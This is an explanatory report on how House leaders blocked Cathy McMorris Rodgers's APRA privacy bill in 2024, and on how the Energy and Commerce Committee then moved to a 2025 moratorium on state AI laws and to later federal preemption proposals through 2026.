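On Tuesday 25 June, McMorris Rodgers met the committee's Republicans to address their concerns, and afterward she called the discussion constructive. Bob Latta and Buddy Carter, who had both voted for the ADPPA, openly expressed doubts, and Carter said many Republicans on the committee were wary of the private right of action. He told Axios he was still trying to get the bill out of committee, with a commitment that it would go to the House floor. McMorris Rodgers and Pallone formally introduced the bill that night.

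On Wednesday, Scalise, by then the House majority leader, told The Hill that people had been raising concerns about the bill "for months" and pointed to the private right of action (*Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*).

That evening, Republican leaders held a call with the committee's Republican members. Punchbowl News reported that Scalise and Speaker Mike Johnson had arranged it and had left McMorris Rodgers out. According to IAPP's summary of Punchbowl's story, Scalise criticized the bill on the call and said that she had not let him intervene in the drafting. Axios (2024) also reported the call but did not mention that she was excluded. None of the participants quoted by name in Axios, IAPP or The Hill described what Scalise said on the call.

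The markup was due to begin at 10 a.m. on Thursday, with ten other bills on the agenda. About five minutes before then, a Republican staff member came into the room and announced that it was canceled. Eshoo and Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican on the committee, found out at the same time as the public.

McMorris Rodgers told reporters that "we needed to regroup" and blamed "confusion and misrepresentation" about what the bill did. She said she had believed at the start of the week that she had the votes in committee. But she said leadership wanted more time and did not support the bill as it stood. "This is not how the House is supposed to operate," she added. Pallone called the leaders' interference "outrageous". Johnson said only that he was committed to building consensus on a privacy bill.

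An anonymous Republican lawmaker gave Axios an account less sympathetic to McMorris Rodgers. The lawmaker said that Johnson and Scalise had spoken to her several times beforehand, and that she could have avoided the cancellation if she had taken in what they were telling her. This fits Scalise's public remark that the concerns went back months. The leaders could have warned her repeatedly and still bypassed her at the end, so both accounts could be true.

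In December 2025, The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws* described the leaders' intervention alongside lobbying by companies that use personal data to target advertising. The lobbying may have influenced the leaders, but the article does not show that it did. The committee never rescheduled a vote on the APRA, and the bill died there.

### The trade her party's leaders rejected

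McMorris Rodgers was willing to accept private lawsuits in exchange for preemption. Cantwell told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Press Herald, that McMorris Rodgers approached her in December 2023 about reviving the negotiations. When they released the draft, Cantwell said a federal law had to give consumers "the ability to enforce" their rights. Democrats controlled the Senate, so a bill that didn't allow private lawsuits had little chance of becoming law that year.

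Scalise objected to that part of the deal. The bill contained the preemption that Republicans had pushed for, though an unnamed House Republican aide told Axios that the preemption terms also needed more work. By blocking the bill, the leaders gave up their best chance of preempting state privacy laws in that Congress.

Republicans had accepted private lawsuits before. In 2022, all 24 who voted in committee supported the ADPPA, which allowed such lawsuits after a two-year delay. The APRA had no such delay. Republicans had also since won control of the House, and with an election coming in November 2024, they may have expected to get better terms by waiting. That is a guess, but it is consistent with what they did later. The SECURE Data Act, the privacy bill they wrote without Democrats, would block both stronger state laws and private lawsuits, as Schakowsky (2026) complained in *Opening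 Statement as Prepared for Delivery*. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) also opposed that bill and again asked Congress for a floor.

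## How her committee moved from privacy preemption to state AI laws

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, succeeded McMorris Rodgers as chair in January 2025, and by mid-May his committee had approved the AI moratorium. A think tank had suggested a moratorium to the committee six weeks earlier, in reply to questions about a new privacy bill. But Guthrie said the language came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force, and from other task force members.

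### From a privacy bill to a moratorium

Guthrie started again instead of bringing back the APRA, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Committee Seeks Comment on New Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Framework* (2025), and wanted a bill "that can get across the finish line". In February he and his vice chair, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, formed an all-Republican privacy working group. Obernolte was a member, according to Mondaq.

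On 21 February Guthrie and Joyce asked for public comments in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Privacy Working Group Request For Information* (2025). Like McMorris Rodgers, they wrote that privacy laws sometimes conflicted, and they asked how much state law a federal act should preempt. They also asked about the costs and benefits of giving "expert agencies" sole authority to enforce the act, which would rule out private lawsuits. In a section on AI, they noted that most state privacy laws already regulated AI through rules on automated decisions, and that a growing number of states were passing separate AI laws. They asked how a federal privacy law should account for both.

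Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, answered only that section. On 3 April, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to preempt state AI rules that burden interstate commerce. In case Congress could not agree on a federal AI framework, he proposed an alternative, a "learning period moratorium" on certain new AI rules at every level of government. He also advised Congress to deal with state AI laws "separately from baseline privacy legislation", whereas McMorris Rodgers had wanted a privacy law first.

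It is unclear how much his letter mattered. R Street had published the idea a year earlier, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked witnesses about a "learning period moratorium" the week before the House text came out. In the IAPP article *Policy analysis*, Zweifel-Keegan took this as a sign that lawmakers in the two chambers had been coordinating. According to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), Guthrie credited Obernolte and the task force members. R Street may have supplied the idea and Obernolte's group the wording. Unlike Thierer's proposal, the House text restrained only states and local governments, and it covered laws they had already passed.

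### What the May 2025 text would have done

Guthrie released the text on Sunday 11 May, two days before the markup. It was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority. Republicans could therefore enact the moratorium without Democratic votes, which they could not have done with a privacy bill.

The Senate's Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. The committee paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems, partly with commercial AI. Guthrie argued that state AI laws could put that investment at risk. Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find the connection between the moratorium and the funding contrived.

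The House version, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition would have covered many scoring programs that few people would call AI.

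The exceptions were hard to follow, but Zweifel-Keegan thought states could still enforce laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like any other technology with a similar function. Obernolte likewise said states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI. The House version also exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

That may have been the intention, but the drafters joined the main conditions with "and". Read literally, the exception covered only laws whose primary purpose was to help AI and that also imposed no special requirements on it. An ordinary consumer protection law would fail the first condition. A state could have replied that such a law doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exception, and a court might well have agreed.

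The effect on state privacy laws was clearer. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws had provisions that applied only to automated decisions. States could not have enforced those provisions, but could probably have kept enforcing the rest of their privacy laws. He was less sure about Illinois's biometric law.

If a property company scored a Colorado renter with its own software, the moratorium would have kept the state from enforcing either its new AI law or the renter's right under the Colorado Privacy Act to opt out of automated profiling. Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general in Colorado, confirmed to IAPP that the ban would cover the opt-out. He thought the state might still sue over the same conduct as an unfair or deceptive practice if its complaint left out the words "automated decision making." McMorris Rodgers's April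 2024 draft would also have put the state opt-out at risk, but it would have given the renter a federal one.

### The committee and House votes

Accounts of the markup give two results, 29–24 and 30–24, which are votes on different parts of the bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's official record of votes, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows that members approved the communications section, which contained the moratorium, 29 to 24, and the health section 30 to 24. Frank Pallone's amendment to strike the moratorium failed 24 to 29. The committee had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so the 29-vote totals are consistent with party-line votes with one Republican missing.

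The full House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on 22 May with the moratorium still in it, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Most of the bill concerned taxes, spending and immigration, so the vote is poor evidence of how many members supported the moratorium.

### The hearing on 21 May 2025

The day before the House vote, a subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. Guthrie's committee had planned it before the markup, but the transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), shows that it became a debate about the moratorium.

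Delivering Guthrie's opening statement, Joyce said that state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January and that the resulting patchwork was "creating confusion and inconsistency". He argued that small firms facing 50 sets of rules would struggle to compete with large companies that could afford to comply. McMorris Rodgers had made nearly the same argument about privacy a year earlier.

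Her count better measured the burden on business, though, because she counted laws that states had passed. Most bills never become law, and many of the AI bills were narrow. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified that about half of the proposed state legislation dealt with deepfakes. Joyce also said the committee was working on a national framework to protect consumers, but the reconciliation bill did not contain one.

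Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but she objected to the people offering the solution. She said the Republican speaker and majority leader had killed the committee's bipartisan privacy bill as soon as large technology companies lobbied against it, and were now asking Americans to accept a "ridiculous alternative". The public record does not establish that lobbying was the reason.

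Pallone was defending his party's position on the budget bill in another committee, so Kim Schrier of Washington State read his statement. Pallone said Republicans were suspending state laws for ten years "without any proposed replacement". He argued that a proper AI law would regulate AI and preempt only state rules within its own scope. He noted that the bipartisan AI task force had recommended studying preemption and using precise definitions if Congress did preempt state laws. He wanted Congress to protect people from AI by returning to a privacy law with data minimization, an approach he and McMorris Rodgers had both argued for in 2023.

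Obernolte linked the privacy bills to the moratorium most directly. He said states had passed privacy laws before Congress did, felt a "creative ownership" over them, and had become the chief opponents of a federal standard. He called this "an object lesson" in why Congress needed a moratorium before the same thing happened with AI.

His account fits the ADPPA's defeat in 2022 better than the APRA's in 2024, when his own party's leaders objected to allowing private lawsuits. Keeping states from passing privacy laws would not have removed that objection.

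Obernolte and Trahan also disagreed about how a moratorium would affect Congress. Obernolte said nobody wanted it to last ten years and that its length would motivate "everyone" to negotiate. Trahan called it another "disincentive" to act. Trahan had the better argument about industry's incentives. Companies facing strict state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in return for preemption, which was the trade McMorris Rodgers had offered them. A moratorium would have given AI companies much of what they wanted from that trade before they accepted any federal duties.

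Thierer, who also testified, cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. That law stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access, at first for three years. It is a useful example of Congress pausing state action without setting up a full federal system, but the law was shorter and much narrower than a ten-year ban on enforcing AI laws.

Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding, PolitiFact reported. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, which President Trump signed three days later.

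### How the moratorium differed from her approach

| | McMorris Rodgers's privacy bills | AI moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules supplied | Limits on collecting and using data, individual rights and security duties; rules on algorithms until June 2024 | None for AI companies |
| State laws spared | 16 to 19 listed exceptions | Laws that help AI and, as its sponsors read it, general laws; criminal provisions in the House version |
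| Duration | Permanent | Ten years |
| Private lawsuits | Allowed for listed violations | No federal right to sue; effect on suits under state law unclear |
| Bipartisan support | Democratic co-authors; ADPPA approved 53–2 in committee | Approved 29–24 in committee; removed 99–1 in the Senate |

The entry on lawsuits is uncertain because the moratorium provided only that no state "may enforce" its AI laws. A person suing under one of those laws could have argued that she was not the state, and the company she sued could have answered that a state court would be enforcing the law for her. The drafters listed "civil liability" among the requirements that could make a law lose its exception, which favors the company's reading.

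The moratorium had some Democratic support outside Congress. A spokesman for Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who had signed his state's AI law, told IAPP that Polis generally supported a moratorium to give Congress time to act. Maria Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers's partner on the APRA, also wanted national AI standards but told Privacy Daily that the House language was "probably too broad".

The committee's own work suggests that its effort to preempt state AI laws continued its effort on privacy. Its members turned to AI while asking for comments on a privacy bill, kept arguing against a patchwork of state laws, and cited the failure of privacy preemption as a reason to act sooner on AI. In December 2023, McMorris Rodgers's staff had complained that differing state privacy laws were holding back AI developers. Her last bill might also have preempted state opt-outs from automated decisions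 without replacing them.

That was a possible side effect of a privacy law, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state AI rules on purpose. This difference is the main argument that the committee broke with McMorris Rodgers's approach. She asked states to give up their privacy laws in exchange for federal duties, and by 2024 she had accepted private lawsuits as part of that exchange. Guthrie's committee offered states nothing comparable. It also acted on state AI laws before it had a privacy bill, whereas she had put privacy first.

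On duration alone, she was asking states to give up more. Her privacy preemption would have lasted until Congress repealed it, while states could have resumed enforcing their AI laws after ten years.

The evidence for continuity is mostly about the arguments and the people involved, while the evidence for a break is about what the law would have done. What the law would have done should count for more in judging whether the moratorium was her policy, because people who complain about a patchwork of state laws can favor very different remedies.

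### Preemption since the moratorium failed

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and asked White House advisers to propose legislation to preempt state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so those laws remained in force unless a court or Congress overrode them.

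Guthrie's privacy working group produced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. Joyce introduced it with Obernolte among its sponsors, and it was still in committee in August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). The National Law Review noted that it would preempt any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Fitzgerald, in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, told the committee in June that this was the most expansive wording available. McMorris Rodgers's bills had used "covered by", which courts generally read more narrowly. EPIC, where Fitzgerald is deputy director, had supported both of those bills despite disliking their preemption terms, but it opposed the SECURE Data Act.

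The SECURE Data Act would not let individuals sue. The FTC and state attorneys general could sue, but only after giving a company 45 days to fix the violation. The bill's data minimization rule is also much weaker than the one McMorris Rodgers proposed. Companies would have to limit collection to what they need for the purposes they disclose, so a company could simply disclose AI training as a purpose. The bill would therefore do little of what she wanted a privacy law to do about AI. Fitzgerald warned that it could also preempt some state laws on AI accountability.

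In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had been on opposite sides of the moratorium, released a draft AI bill together. The bill would preempt state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that, in return, the largest AI developers would face audits twice a year. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

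This draft was closer to McMorris Rodgers's approach than the moratorium was, because it had authors from both parties and offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. In September, senators were negotiating a similar trade. Their draft would override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

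By early December, the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. In 2022, the Energy and Commerce Committee rejected Anna Eshoo's proposal to treat state privacy laws the same way.
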